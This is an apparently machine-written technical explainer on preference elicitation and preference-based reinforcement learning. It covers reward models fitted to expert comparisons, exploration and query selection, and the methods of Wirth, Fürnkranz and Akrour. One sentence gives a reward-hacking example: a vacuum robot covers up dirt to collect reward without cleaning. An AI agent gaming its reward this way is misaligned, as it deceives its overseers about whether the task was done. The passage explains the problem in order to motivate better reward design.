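# Preference elicitation in sequential decision-making: learning how a system behaves while asking an expert what is wanted

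## The problem: neither the system nor the goal is known

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking for judgements. It is a well-known problem in statistical decision theory, with uses such as working out what customers prefer. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) extended it to sequential decision-making in a world where chance plays a part. In this setting, an agent, meaning any program or robot that chooses actions, makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

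Such an agent may start without knowing how the system around it responds to its actions or which outcomes the person it serves would like. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that had to hand a bottle as comfortably as possible to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. The robot can learn how its arm behaves by moving it, but it has to ask what is comfortable for the receiver.

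This work goes by more than one name. Two groups independently introduced the idea of "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, at first for the same thing and now for a wider range of feedback, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The expert is the person whose preferences define the goal, often a paid non-specialist. In many experiments, a program with a hidden reward function answers in the person's place.

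### A decision process with no reward

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. The system dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually with some randomness. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ) of states and actions.

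Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to every step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the version that Wirth and colleagues set out, the agent receives no such number and instead observes which of two trajectories the expert prefers. Experts make mistakes, so their answers are partly random.

The expert compares trajectories, but the agent has to choose a policy, and one policy can produce many different trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey from 2013, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treated the step from comparing trajectories to comparing policies as the central problem. Under the most cautious rule, one policy is better than another only if every trajectory of the first beats every trajectory of the second. That rule almost never applies when chance is involved, so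 most methods give each trajectory a numerical score and compare policies by their average score. The function that assigns the scores is called the reward model, or a utility function in older papers.

Giving each trajectory a single number assumes that the expert could rank any two trajectories. An expert who cares about both speed and safety, but has not settled how much of one to trade for the other, may find some pairs incomparable. In that case, a single number per trajectory cannot represent the expert's preferences.

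### Why not write the reward down

Writing the reward by hand would remove half of the difficulty, and this works for board games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is unclear which function would measure whether the table is clean.

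Wirth and colleagues give four reasons why rewards are hard to design. First, an agent can collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover up the dirt. Second, a reward usually has to guide the agent as well as define the goal, and these purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, deserve an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms cannot handle one, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite penalty. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer has to set the trade-off in numbers before seeing the behaviour it produces.

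Demonstrations can also show what is wanted, but they require someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person can watch and judge but can hardly control. A person could in principle score every step directly, but this would take far too much of their time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

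### The loop

Wirth and colleagues define the process as one in which the algorithm repeatedly queries the expert to learn more about the expert's objectives "while also exploring the system dynamics". A query is one question to the expert, usually which of two trajectories is better. Wirth and colleagues note that decision theorists call this process preference elicitation. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-part definition.

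1. The agent runs its current policy several times and records the trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks a pair of trajectories, or of short segments cut from them, to show the expert.
3. The expert says which is better.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. A reinforcement learning method improves the policy against the refitted reward model.
6. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

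Some methods fit a reward model, some search for a policy directly from the comparisons, and others learn to predict which of two actions the expert would favour. The advantage of a reward model is that it can score new trajectories without further questions to the expert.

In this loop, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, the agent both influences which data exist and decides which of them to have labelled, whereas an ordinary supervised learner fits the examples it is given. A policy that never enters a room produces no trajectories through that room, so nobody can ask the expert about it. Each refit also changes the reward that the policy is learning to maximise, and a method that works well with a fixed reward may adapt too slowly to a changing one.

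### From answers to numbers

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how preferences turn into answers. Nearly all the recent work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write R(τ) for the total reward along trajectory τ. The model then gives the chance that the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂ as

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / [exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))].

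If the totals are equal, the chance is one half. As the gap grows, the chance approaches one along the S-shaped logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

The fit picks the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

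loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) + μ₂ log P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁)],

where the sum runs over all answered queries. If the expert chose τ₁, then μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0. If the expert called the pair equally good, both are one half. The loss is large when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the expert rejected. Because R(τ) is a sum over steps, the fit also spreads the credit for a preferred trajectory over the states and actions in it, and with enough varied comparisons it can work out which steps earned the preference.

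Only the difference R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) appears in the formula. Adding 5 to every trajectory's total leaves every predicted answer the same, so the zero point cannot be learned from any number of answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the learned rewards to have an average of zero.

The reward is ambiguous by more than a constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One family of changes, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a run and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all trajectories start in the same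 state, each total shifts by the same amount and the expert's answers cannot reveal the change. The best policy does not change either, so the ambiguity does no harm. In general, Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision.

Reward functions that fit the expert's comparisons equally well do not always lead to the same policy. Suppose the expert only compares clips of equal length. A constant bonus per step then cancels out of every comparison. But if the agent can end a run early or prolong it, the bonus makes long runs more attractive than short ones, and the policy changes.

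The scale of the rewards is inferred from the expert's inconsistency. Someone who picks τ₁ nine times in ten reveals a larger reward gap than someone who picks it six times in ten. An expert who never wavers reveals only the order, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, so a somewhat noisy expert can be more informative than a perfect one. But a careless expert with strong preferences and a careful expert with weak ones can give the same answers.

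### Two corridors

A small example shows both unknowns. A robot in a hall can take corridor A or corridor B, and either may lead to the kitchen or the balcony, depending on which doors happen to be open. The robot walks down each corridor 10 times and reaches the kitchen 8 times through A and 3 times through B. The expert then makes 10 comparisons, each between a walk that ended in the kitchen and one that ended on the balcony, and prefers the kitchen in 7 of them.

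The estimated dynamics are the observed frequencies, 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. For the reward, let d be the kitchen's reward minus the balcony's. The loss is −7 log P − 3 log(1 − P), with P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and it is smallest when P equals the observed share of 0.7. This gives d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and a loss of 6.11. The loss is 6.93 at d = 0, where the expert would be indifferent, and 7.27 at d = 2, where the kitchen would win far more often than it did.

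Set the balcony's reward to zero, as the model permits. Corridor A is then worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 on average and corridor B 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.25. The advantage of A is

(0.8 − 0.3) × 0.85 = 0.42.

The answer is the product of two factors, one learned by walking and the other by asking, and its sign depends on both. Walking alone would show that A leads to the kitchen more often, which is a reason to avoid A if the expert likes balconies. But if the expert likes the kitchen, asking about that preference would not reveal which corridor is more likely to lead there. Asking the expert which corridor to take works only if the expert already knows where the corridors lead. More generally, Wirth and colleagues point out that comparing actions requires the expert to foresee their long-term outcomes, whereas a finished trajectory can be judged as it stands.

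The example also shows how errors combine. With so little data, the difference of 0.5 between the corridors has a standard error of about 0.19, and the reward gap of 0.85 has one of about 0.69. In their product, 0.42, the walks contribute a standard error of about 0.16 and the answers about 0.35, for a combined standard error of about 0.38. The result is therefore only weak evidence for A. Thousands more walks would barely reduce the combined error, because the 0.35 from the answers would remain, so the next hour is better spent on questions.

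Pace and colleagues proved a general result of the same form for agents that learn the dynamics from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of a transition term and a reward term. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the transition term shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of recorded steps, and the reward term with the inverse square root of the number of answers, so more answers reduce only the reward term. Each term is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the states and actions a good policy would visit.

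If a builder opens a third corridor, the robot needs to walk down it a few times but does not need to ask the expert anything new, because the reward gap between kitchen and balcony is unchanged. A method that compares corridors directly, by showing the expert one walk from each, would have to start again. It would also need more answers to reach the same confidence, because random walks down A and B often end in the same place. Under the estimates above, the expert would favour A's walk only 60% of the time, but would favour a kitchen over a balcony 70% of the time.

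### Two costs, and how to explore

Every run of the policy takes time on the system, and every query takes the expert's attention. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) states the aim as finding the best policy while keeping both totals low. One is usually much harder to obtain than the other. A simulator can run overnight without supervision, whereas the contractors in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds over an average query, or between half an hour and five hours for each task. For this reason Wirth and colleagues focus on reducing the number of queries, and they add that the agent can still learn about the dynamics from a trajectory the expert never sees. In an intensive care unit, runs may be harder to obtain than answers, because each run means treating a patient, and asking for a clinician's opinion is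 easy by comparison.

An algorithm's exploration method determines how it uses both budgets. Most of the methods that Wirth and colleagues reviewed use one exploration method for both unknowns, which the survey calls homogeneous. The agent varies its behaviour to learn the dynamics, and its designers assume that this variety will also give the expert enough to judge, but it may not. If the robot in the example had walked only down corridor A, its ten walks would form 45 pairs, of which only 16 would compare a kitchen with a balcony. The other 29 would compare two kitchens or two balconies. Heterogeneous methods use a separate strategy for each unknown. Riad Akrour and colleagues, for example, use one strategy to search for a good policy and another to choose which behaviour to show the expert. These methods need more interaction with the system, because the policy may need several rounds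 of new trajectories before each question.

Exploration can also be undirected or directed. Undirected exploration relies on random variation in the policy, as when the robot picks a corridor by a weighted coin toss. Directed exploration steers towards whatever is most uncertain, so a robot that has walked down corridor A ten times and corridor B twice would go to B. Wirth and colleagues judge that directed methods usually do better when the policy has few adjustable parameters, but scale badly as the number of parameters grows.

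The survey sorts the timing of questions into three patterns. Under exhaustive querying, the expert judges every pair of trajectories that the algorithm collects, as in the methods of Wirth and Fürnkranz that compare what each action leads to. For the twenty corridor walks, that means 190 questions, 91 of them about two walks with the same ending. Under greedy querying, the agent finds the best policy for its current objective before asking about the result. This saves questions but can waste a great deal of interaction, because the early objective is often wrong. In the example, the expert's first answer favours the balcony 30% of the time, in which case a greedy agent would perfect its route to the balcony before asking again.

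In interleaved querying, the learner stops training early, asks the expert questions, refits the reward model to the answers and resumes training. Christiano and colleagues ask after a single round of policy improvement. Interleaving keeps the questions about the agent's current behaviour, and the designer can set the ratio of trajectories to questions according to how hard each is to obtain.

The algorithm must also choose which pair to show the expert. One good measure is ensemble disagreement, which is how much the predictions of several separately trained reward models differ. It is better than choosing the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, since an answer can be unpredictable either because the model has not learned the expert's preference or because the expert has none. For two walks that both end in the kitchen, a model predicts an even split, the least predictable answer, and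 the expert's reply teaches nothing. Kaufmann and colleagues raise this objection to selecting pairs by the average entropy of the predicted answers, and add that such pairs are also the hardest for a person to judge. With ensemble disagreement, the algorithm would pass over the two kitchen walks because all the models would predict an even split.

Even a well-chosen measure of uncertainty can lead the agent to ask about parts of the system that no sensible policy would visit. The agent may also need to visit states that are probably bad, only because the expert's verdict on them would improve the reward model, a conflict that does not arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues listed how to combine exploration of the preferences with exploration of the policy in a principled way as one of the field's open problems. Six years later, Kaufmann and colleagues listed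 about two dozen strategies for selecting questions, which weigh uncertainty against factors such as a question's difficulty and its overlap with earlier ones. They still found no settled rule for choosing among these strategies, and in some experiments picking pairs at random had done about as well.

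## Wirth and Fürnkranz: comparing what each action leads to

Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) presented one of the earliest methods in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm*. It compared every available action with every other, so it did not need to select its questions. Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz then worked on learning more from each comparison.

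### Trying every action

The method, preference-based policy iteration, has no reward model. It learns to rank the actions available in each state.

1. The algorithm samples a set of states.
2. In each state it takes every possible action in turn, and after that first action it follows the current policy. Each such run is a roll-out, and the algorithm makes several for every action.
3. The expert, or a program in the expert's place, compares trajectories that began with different first actions. If those that began with action a win significantly more often than those that began with b, the algorithm records that a is better than b in this state.
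4. A learning algorithm fits a ranking model to these records, with one classifier for each pair of actions. In a new state the classifiers vote, and the votes put the actions in order.
5. The new policy takes the top-ranked action everywhere, and the process starts again from that policy.

The comparisons show what an action leads to under the current policy, which may be poor. A good action can lose early comparisons because the current policy chooses badly from the resulting position. Later rounds can correct this, since they repeat the comparison with a better policy.

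The method is based on an algorithm that Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published in 2003 for ordinary numerical rewards. In the variant that Fürnkranz and colleagues used for comparison, the algorithm learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two actions were equally good and a third was terrible, it learned nothing from that state, whereas the preference-based method learns that the third action is worse than the other two.

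### Two case studies in simulation

Fürnkranz and colleagues first measured how much the extra comparisons helped. Instead of an expert, a program compared actions by the average total reward of their roll-outs, so that the older algorithm could run on the same data. One task was to keep a pole balanced on a cart for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds. The other was to rock an underpowered car out of a valley in fewer than 75 steps. Both tasks normally have three actions, but the experimenters also divided the range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions. They ran each of 75 combinations of settings ten times.

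With three actions on the pole task, the older algorithm could use 59% of the sampled states and the preference-based one 74%. With nine actions, the older algorithm could use only 27%, because a single clear winner becomes rare when many actions are nearly alike, while the preference-based one could use 78%. The older algorithm also found a good enough policy less often as the number of actions grew, while the success rate of the preference-based one stayed about constant. A third variant used the new ranking model but trained it only on comparisons that involved a clear best action. It declined like the older algorithm, so the gain came from the additional comparisons and not from the ranking model.

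The second case study was a simulated cancer treatment in which a numerical reward would have been hard to justify. The state consists of tumour size and toxicity, the harm done by the drug. Each month for six months, the policy picks one of four doses between 0.1 and 1.0. Raising the dose by 0.1 makes the tumour 0.12 smaller and the toxicity 0.12 higher, and the risk of death grows exponentially with the sum of tumour size and toxicity. To treat this as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, earlier researchers had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death.

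Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced those numbers with a rule for comparing two treatments. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that ends in death. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity and the final tumour size. Otherwise the two can't be compared, and neither can two treatments that both end in death. The algorithm was trained on 1,000 simulated patients, with ten pairs of trajectories for each pair of doses in a state.

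On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a better average rank for survival than any of the four fixed doses or a policy of random doses, and the differences were statistically significant. No random mixture of the fixed doses could beat the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity, but some mixture could beat the random policy. The study shows that the method can work when some outcomes are incomparable. But fixed and random doses are weak competitors, and the experimenters did not compare the learned policy with one trained on the earlier numerical reward. The answers also came from an error-free rule, while a clinician would sometimes be inconsistent.

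### The price in comparisons

Four doses form six pairs, so ten comparisons per pair make 60 for every state. Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), calculates the number of comparisons needed for tasks with three actions. Even the smallest settings in the 2012 experiments, ten states and ten roll-outs per action, require 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 comparisons before the policy first changes.

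The number is so high because each answer helps rank only two actions in one state. A trajectory may pass through 100 further states, but the algorithm learns nothing about the choices made there. It also discards all its records after every policy update and starts collecting again.

Asking about fewer actions per state does not solve the problem. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested a version that compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state. It learned about as much from each comparison but needed more interaction with the system. With five actions, ten sets of roll-outs can cover every action in two states, which gives up to 20 comparisons, or two actions in each of five states, which gives only five comparisons.

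Step 2 also requires a simulator that can start in any state. To compare four doses fairly, the algorithm needs four copies of the same patient, with the same tumour and toxicity, which a simulator can supply but a hospital cannot. Fürnkranz and colleagues called such a simulator a strong prerequisite and named learning without it as their next aim.

### Spreading one answer over several states

When an expert prefers one whole trajectory to another, the preference doesn't show which of the choices along the way made the difference. Working this out is called the temporal credit assignment problem. The 2012 method avoids it by giving all the credit to the first action. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-Based Feedback*, instead divide the credit among all the states in which the two trajectories can be compared.

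Suppose two trajectories pass through K states in common and take different actions there. The method assumes that the reason for the expert's preference lies in these shared states. Before the expert answers, the preferred trajectory's action has an even chance of being the better one in each of them. The method also assumes that the chance of winning the comparison equals the share of the K states in which a trajectory took the better action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the winner's action was the better one in any particular shared state:

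P(winner's action was better) = (K + 1) / (2K).

For example, a robot carries soup through a building with two junctions. On the first run it turns left and later takes the ramp. On the second it turns right and later takes the stairs. The expert prefers the first run. Beforehand there were four equally likely possibilities:

| Better choices on the first run | Probability before the answer | Assumed chance that the first run wins | Probability after the answer |
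|---|---|---|---|
| left and ramp | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| left only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ramp only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Turning left was the better choice in the first two rows, so its probability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The ramp also gets 3/4. With three shared junctions, each choice would get 2/3, and with ten it would get 0.55, only slightly above chance. If the runs share only one state, the probability is 1, and the method gives that state all the credit, as the 2012 method does.

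The algorithm needs more than one answer to tell whether the left turn or the ramp made a run better. It keeps a table with a value for every pair of actions in every state and moves each value part of the way towards the new estimate. If the values start at 0.5 and move a fifth of the way each time, the left turn and the ramp both stand at 0.55 after the first answer. The robot then makes one run with a left turn and the stairs and another with a right turn and the ramp, and the expert again prefers the run with the left turn. The left turn rises to 0.59, and the ramp falls to 0.49, losing the credit it wrongly gained from the first answer.

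This works only if different runs pass through the same states, so all runs in a round start in the same state. Each run follows the current policy until it enters a state that an earlier run in the round has visited, where it may try a different action. The simulator no longer has to start in arbitrary states, but the set of states must be finite, since two runs through a continuous space would almost never reach the same state again. The assumption about the cause of the preference would be sound if the robot acted optimally everywhere outside the shared states. It is weakest early in training, when the current policy may make its worst mistakes in those other states.

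To choose actions in the shared states, Wirth and Fürnkranz adapted EXP3, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change at any time. For a state with |A| actions, the chance of choosing action a is

π(a | s) = η/|A| + (1 − η) · exp(ηGₐ/|A|) / Σ_b exp(ηG_b/|A|).

Gₐ adds up the estimated values of action a from all rounds so far, each divided by the probability that the rule gave the action at the time. This division raises the scores of actions that had low probabilities. The first term guarantees every action a minimum chance, which is about 12% with three actions and η = 0.35. The robot therefore keeps producing some behaviour that is inferior by its current estimates, which gives the expert a chance to disagree with them. The robot also has to rely on this randomness to explore the system dynamics.

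### When every step counts the same

The probability rule ignores how long each run continued after a shared state. In the same year, Wirth and Fürnkranz presented a second algorithm, Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo, that uses this information (*EPMC*, 2013). It assumes that every step of a run contributed equally to the run's total reward.

Consider two attempts at balancing a pole, where longer is better. The first lasts 12 steps and the second 8, and the expert prefers the first. Both pass through the same state, the first attempt after 2 steps and the second after 4. If every step contributed equally, the first attempt earned 10/12 of its total after that state and the second 4/8 of its own. Leaving out any discount on later rewards, the ratio of what remained is

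(10/12) / (4/8) = 1.67

times the ratio of the two totals. The expert's answer reveals only that the ratio of the totals is above 1, so EPMC uses 1 as a cautious estimate. It concludes that the first attempt's action in the shared state led to 1.67 times as much reward. At one point per step the true figure is 10/4 = 2.5, so the estimate is too low but favours the right action. Had the first attempt reached the shared state after 6 steps and the second after 2, the same calculation would give 0.67. That would contradict the expert, and EPMC discards such estimates.

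The assumption suits tasks with a fixed reward or penalty per step, such as balancing for as long as possible or finding the shortest route. Wirth's thesis also includes games in which only the final result counts, because almost every step in them earns the same reward, zero. This is less convincing, because the part of such a game that follows a shared state contains the whole result, however long it takes, so there is no basis for correcting for length.

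Wirth tested the effect of varying step rewards using a five-by-five grid with random penalties for each step. The table gives the percentage by which EPMC's policy fell short of one trained on the actual penalties.

| Standard deviation of the penalties, relative to their average | Average penalty of 10 | Average penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| one fifth | 10.2% | 9.5% |
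| one third | 16.4% | 17.1% |

The loss grows gradually as the variation increases relative to the average. But these violations of the assumption are mild, because the penalties vary around a common average and partly cancel over a route. If a robot walks well for 99 steps and drops a glass on the hundredth, that one step determines the expert's verdict, and the grid experiment doesn't show that the loss would be small in such cases. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 survey that many tasks do not satisfy the assumption.

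### What the credit rules achieved

The original experiments with EPMC used the car in the valley, the balanced pole and the acrobot, a two-jointed arm that must swing up to a given height. EPMC did better than the probability rule. It learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that receives a numerical reward at every step, but its final policies were almost as good or better.

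Wirth's thesis compared the two credit rules on the same three kinds of task, with 100 trials per setting and answers generated from a hidden reward. EPMC's rule converged on all three with one question per round. The probability rule converged with one question per round only on the car, and needed 15 for the pole and 45 for the acrobot. On the car and the pole, EPMC's rule had converged by the time the 2012 method would have completed one round.

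Each rule needed a minimum number of questions per round, but asking more than that did not help. Updating the policy and then asking about the new behaviour worked better, which supports the interleaved querying that later methods adopted.

The thesis also separates two reasons why preferences carry less information than rewards: a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong the preference is, and it is hard to assign to individual steps. When Wirth gave the algorithm the exact size of each preference, the results improved only slightly. SARSA still did clearly better on the pole task. Wirth attributes this to SARSA receiving feedback in every state, whereas the preference methods learn only where trajectories overlap. By this account, the second reason matters much more than the first.

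These low question counts exclude the questions asked while tuning the method. Wirth chose the settings by trying 1,000 combinations, which takes none of an expert's time when a program answers the questions. The choice mattered because extreme values of η slowed learning and the best value differed by task, at about 0.35 for the pole and 0.6 for the acrobot. Someone using the method with a human expert would have to guess the settings or ask the expert many more questions.

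### Ranking policies or scoring them

By 2013 researchers had asked experts to compare actions, states and whole trajectories. In their preliminary survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz treated each of these comparisons as a preference between two sequences of state-action pairs. A preference between actions compares two sequences of length one that begin in the same state. A preference for state s₁ over state s₂ becomes a set of comparisons between sequences of length one, pairing every action in s₁ with every action in s₂. A preference between trajectories compares two long sequences.

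Wirth and Fürnkranz then divide the methods by how they turn preferences between trajectories into preferences between policies. Relational methods rank policies directly, and value-based methods give each policy a number. A natural relational rule is to prefer policy A to policy B if a trajectory from A is more likely to beat one from B than to lose to it. They point out that this rule can produce a cycle of preferences between policies even if the expert ranks trajectories consistently.

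Take nine trajectories that the expert ranks from 1, the worst, to 9, the best. Each of three policies produces three of them with equal probability:

- A produces 2, 4 and 9.
- B produces 1, 6 and 8.
- C produces 3, 5 and 7.

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. An algorithm that always switches to the winner of a direct comparison would cycle through the three policies forever.

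Fürnkranz and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule in 2012, based on stochastic dominance. One policy is better than another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce one that good or better. Under suitable technical conditions this rule is transitive, so it avoids such cycles, but it often cannot rank two policies. A is more likely than B to produce at least a 9 but less likely to produce at least a 6, so neither dominates. The same is true of the other two pairs.

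With numerical values, we can always compare policies, but the result depends on how far apart the trajectories' values are as well as on their order. If the values equal the ranks, all three policies average 5. If the best trajectory has a value of 20 instead, A's average is well above the other two. The expert's ranking is the same in both cases, so a value-based method needs a further assumption, such as the Bradley-Terry model, to choose between these sets of values. But it does not need new answers from the expert for every new pair of policies, as a direct ranking does.

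### A reward model without the dynamics

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, moved to the value-based side and dropped the requirement that trajectories meet. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s) and define the reward as a weighted sum of them, r(s) = w · φ(s). The total reward of a trajectory is then w · ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) is the discounted sum of the features along it. If the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the weights should satisfy

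w · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) > 0.

The algorithm computes both sums from recorded trajectories, so it can fit the weights without knowing the system dynamics. Fitting the weights also assigns the credit. A feature's weight applies in every state that has the feature, even if no two trajectories share that state.

The simpler of two fitting methods chooses weights between −1 and 1 to maximise the sum of these differences over all answers. Violated preferences count double, so a difference of 3 adds 3 if it is in the right direction and subtracts 6 if it is in the wrong one. The other method uses Bayesian sampling to draw many possible sets of weights and estimate their uncertainty. The simpler method took less than 0.1 seconds, while the Bayesian one took 80 to 150 seconds. The simpler method did well on all the tasks tried, so the extra computation brought no consistent benefit.

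The algorithm also reuses all the data the agent has collected about the system. If a robot once moved from the hall to the kitchen, that record remains true after the expert's answers change the reward for being in the kitchen. Before each policy update, the algorithm recalculates the reward for every recorded step, including steps from trajectories the expert never saw, and uses them all to estimate how good each action is in the long run. The 2017 survey found that most other methods without a model of the dynamics could not reuse their data this way.

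A limit on each policy update controls exploration. The new policy gives more probability to actions with higher estimated value, but it may differ from the old one only by a fixed amount, measured by relative entropy. Random variation in behaviour therefore fades slowly, and the expert continues to see different trajectories. Each round produces ten trajectories, and the expert compares the one with the highest predicted reward to the best found so far. The expert answers two questions in the first round and one in each later round.

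In the experiments, a hidden reward provided the answers, and the method learned a small grid task, balancing a bicycle, swinging up a pendulum and the acrobot in 15 to 40 rounds each. On the grid it outperformed a 2014 method by Riad Akrour and colleagues. On the acrobot, where the score is a penalty for the number of steps taken, its median over ten trials was −211.3 after 15 rounds, compared with −385.2 for EPMC. The acrobot result reflects both the new way of assigning credit and the new method's ability to generalise between similar states, whereas EPMC uses a table to learn about each state separately.

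Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann concluded that random exploration is sufficient if the algorithm can control how quickly it declines. Their acrobot experiment shows that it isn't always enough, because a random policy rarely reaches the goal within the 500 steps allowed, and two runs that both fail give the expert no reason to prefer either. They had to ensure that every trial produced a preference within its first three rounds.

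### How the field explored by 2017

Most of the methods that Wirth and colleagues reviewed in 2017 relied on the same kind of exploration. The survey lists nine papers, including those on the two credit-assignment algorithms and the 2016 method, that used only undirected variation to learn both how the system behaves and what the expert wants. Several others worked from an initial set of preferences and never asked for more. Only a few had an explicit criterion for reducing uncertainty about what the expert wanted, and nobody had compared all of these criteria.

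Wirth and colleagues also found that many algorithms ignored the difference in effort between generating a trajectory and getting an answer from the expert. Methods that ask about every pair of trajectories are the clearest example, because the expert's work grows much faster than the agent's. The 2016 method asks one question for every ten trajectories, but it selects the trajectory predicted to be best, whether or not the answer is likely to be informative.

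## Akrour and successors: choosing which behaviour to show the expert

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag began a line of work with *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) whose main problem is choosing which behaviour to show the expert next. They wanted to train swarms of small robots. Nobody knows in advance what each robot should do for the swarm to behave well, so an expert cannot write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its part. Simulators help little, because simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation and real robots differ slightly. An expert can still rank the robots' attempts, but only a few dozen to a couple of hundred times.

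### A bonus for novelty

In the 2011 system, a neural network with 121 weights turns a robot's eight infrared readings into two motor commands. A tiny change to one weight can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle and alter the rest of the run. A reward model that scored the weights directly would therefore be hard to learn, so Akrour and colleagues score the run instead. An algorithm groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, fewer than 1,000 in the experiments, and describes each run by the share of time spent in each cluster. The reward model is a weighted sum of these shares, J(μ) = w · μ.

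A ranking support vector machine fits the weights. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

for all pairs in which the expert preferred run i to run j. Each preferred run should score at least one point more than the other. ξᵢⱼ is the shortfall when it does not, and C sets the penalty for shortfalls. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method gives no probabilities for the expert's answers.

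Clusters that no demonstrated run has visited get a weight of zero, so the reward model gives a robot no credit for finding something new. The algorithm therefore picks the next policy by

F(μ) = J(μ) + αE(μ),

where E measures how much a run differs from the most similar one the expert has already seen. The factor α rises when a demonstration improves on earlier ones and falls when it does not.

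An evolution strategy searches for the policy with the highest F. In each generation it makes seven random variations of the best network so far, runs them all and keeps the best. One task used ten generations between demonstrations, so the robot made 70 runs for each one shown to the expert.

In that task, the robot had to cross a maze using sensors that reach only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall look the same to it. It reached the far end after 39 demonstrations on average, whereas the same evolutionary search needed 140 when the expert judged every candidate. In another task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the reward model reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. Searching for novelty alone did poorly on both tasks. It was faster only on a four-by-four grid, where it needed 20 demonstrations and the full method needed about 30.

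A program stood in for the expert, and the robots were simulated, although the method was meant to avoid simulators. The expert also had to place each new run in a ranking of all earlier ones. With 38 earlier runs, this can take six pairwise comparisons, so counting only demonstrations underestimates the expert's work.

### The expected utility of selection

A novelty bonus favours unfamiliar behaviour even if the expert is almost certain to dislike it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a criterion that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had developed for recommending products. Suppose the robot shows one new run, the expert compares it with the best run so far, and the robot keeps the winner. The expected utility of selection is the average value of that winner:

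EUS(x) = E_w[max(w · u_x, w · u_best)].

Here u_x describes the new run, u_best describes the best run so far, and the average is over all reward functions w that fit the expert's previous answers.

In the following example, two reward functions are equally likely.

| Behaviour | Value under reward function 1 | Value under reward function 2 | Average value | Expected value of the winner against the current best |
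|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | – |
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

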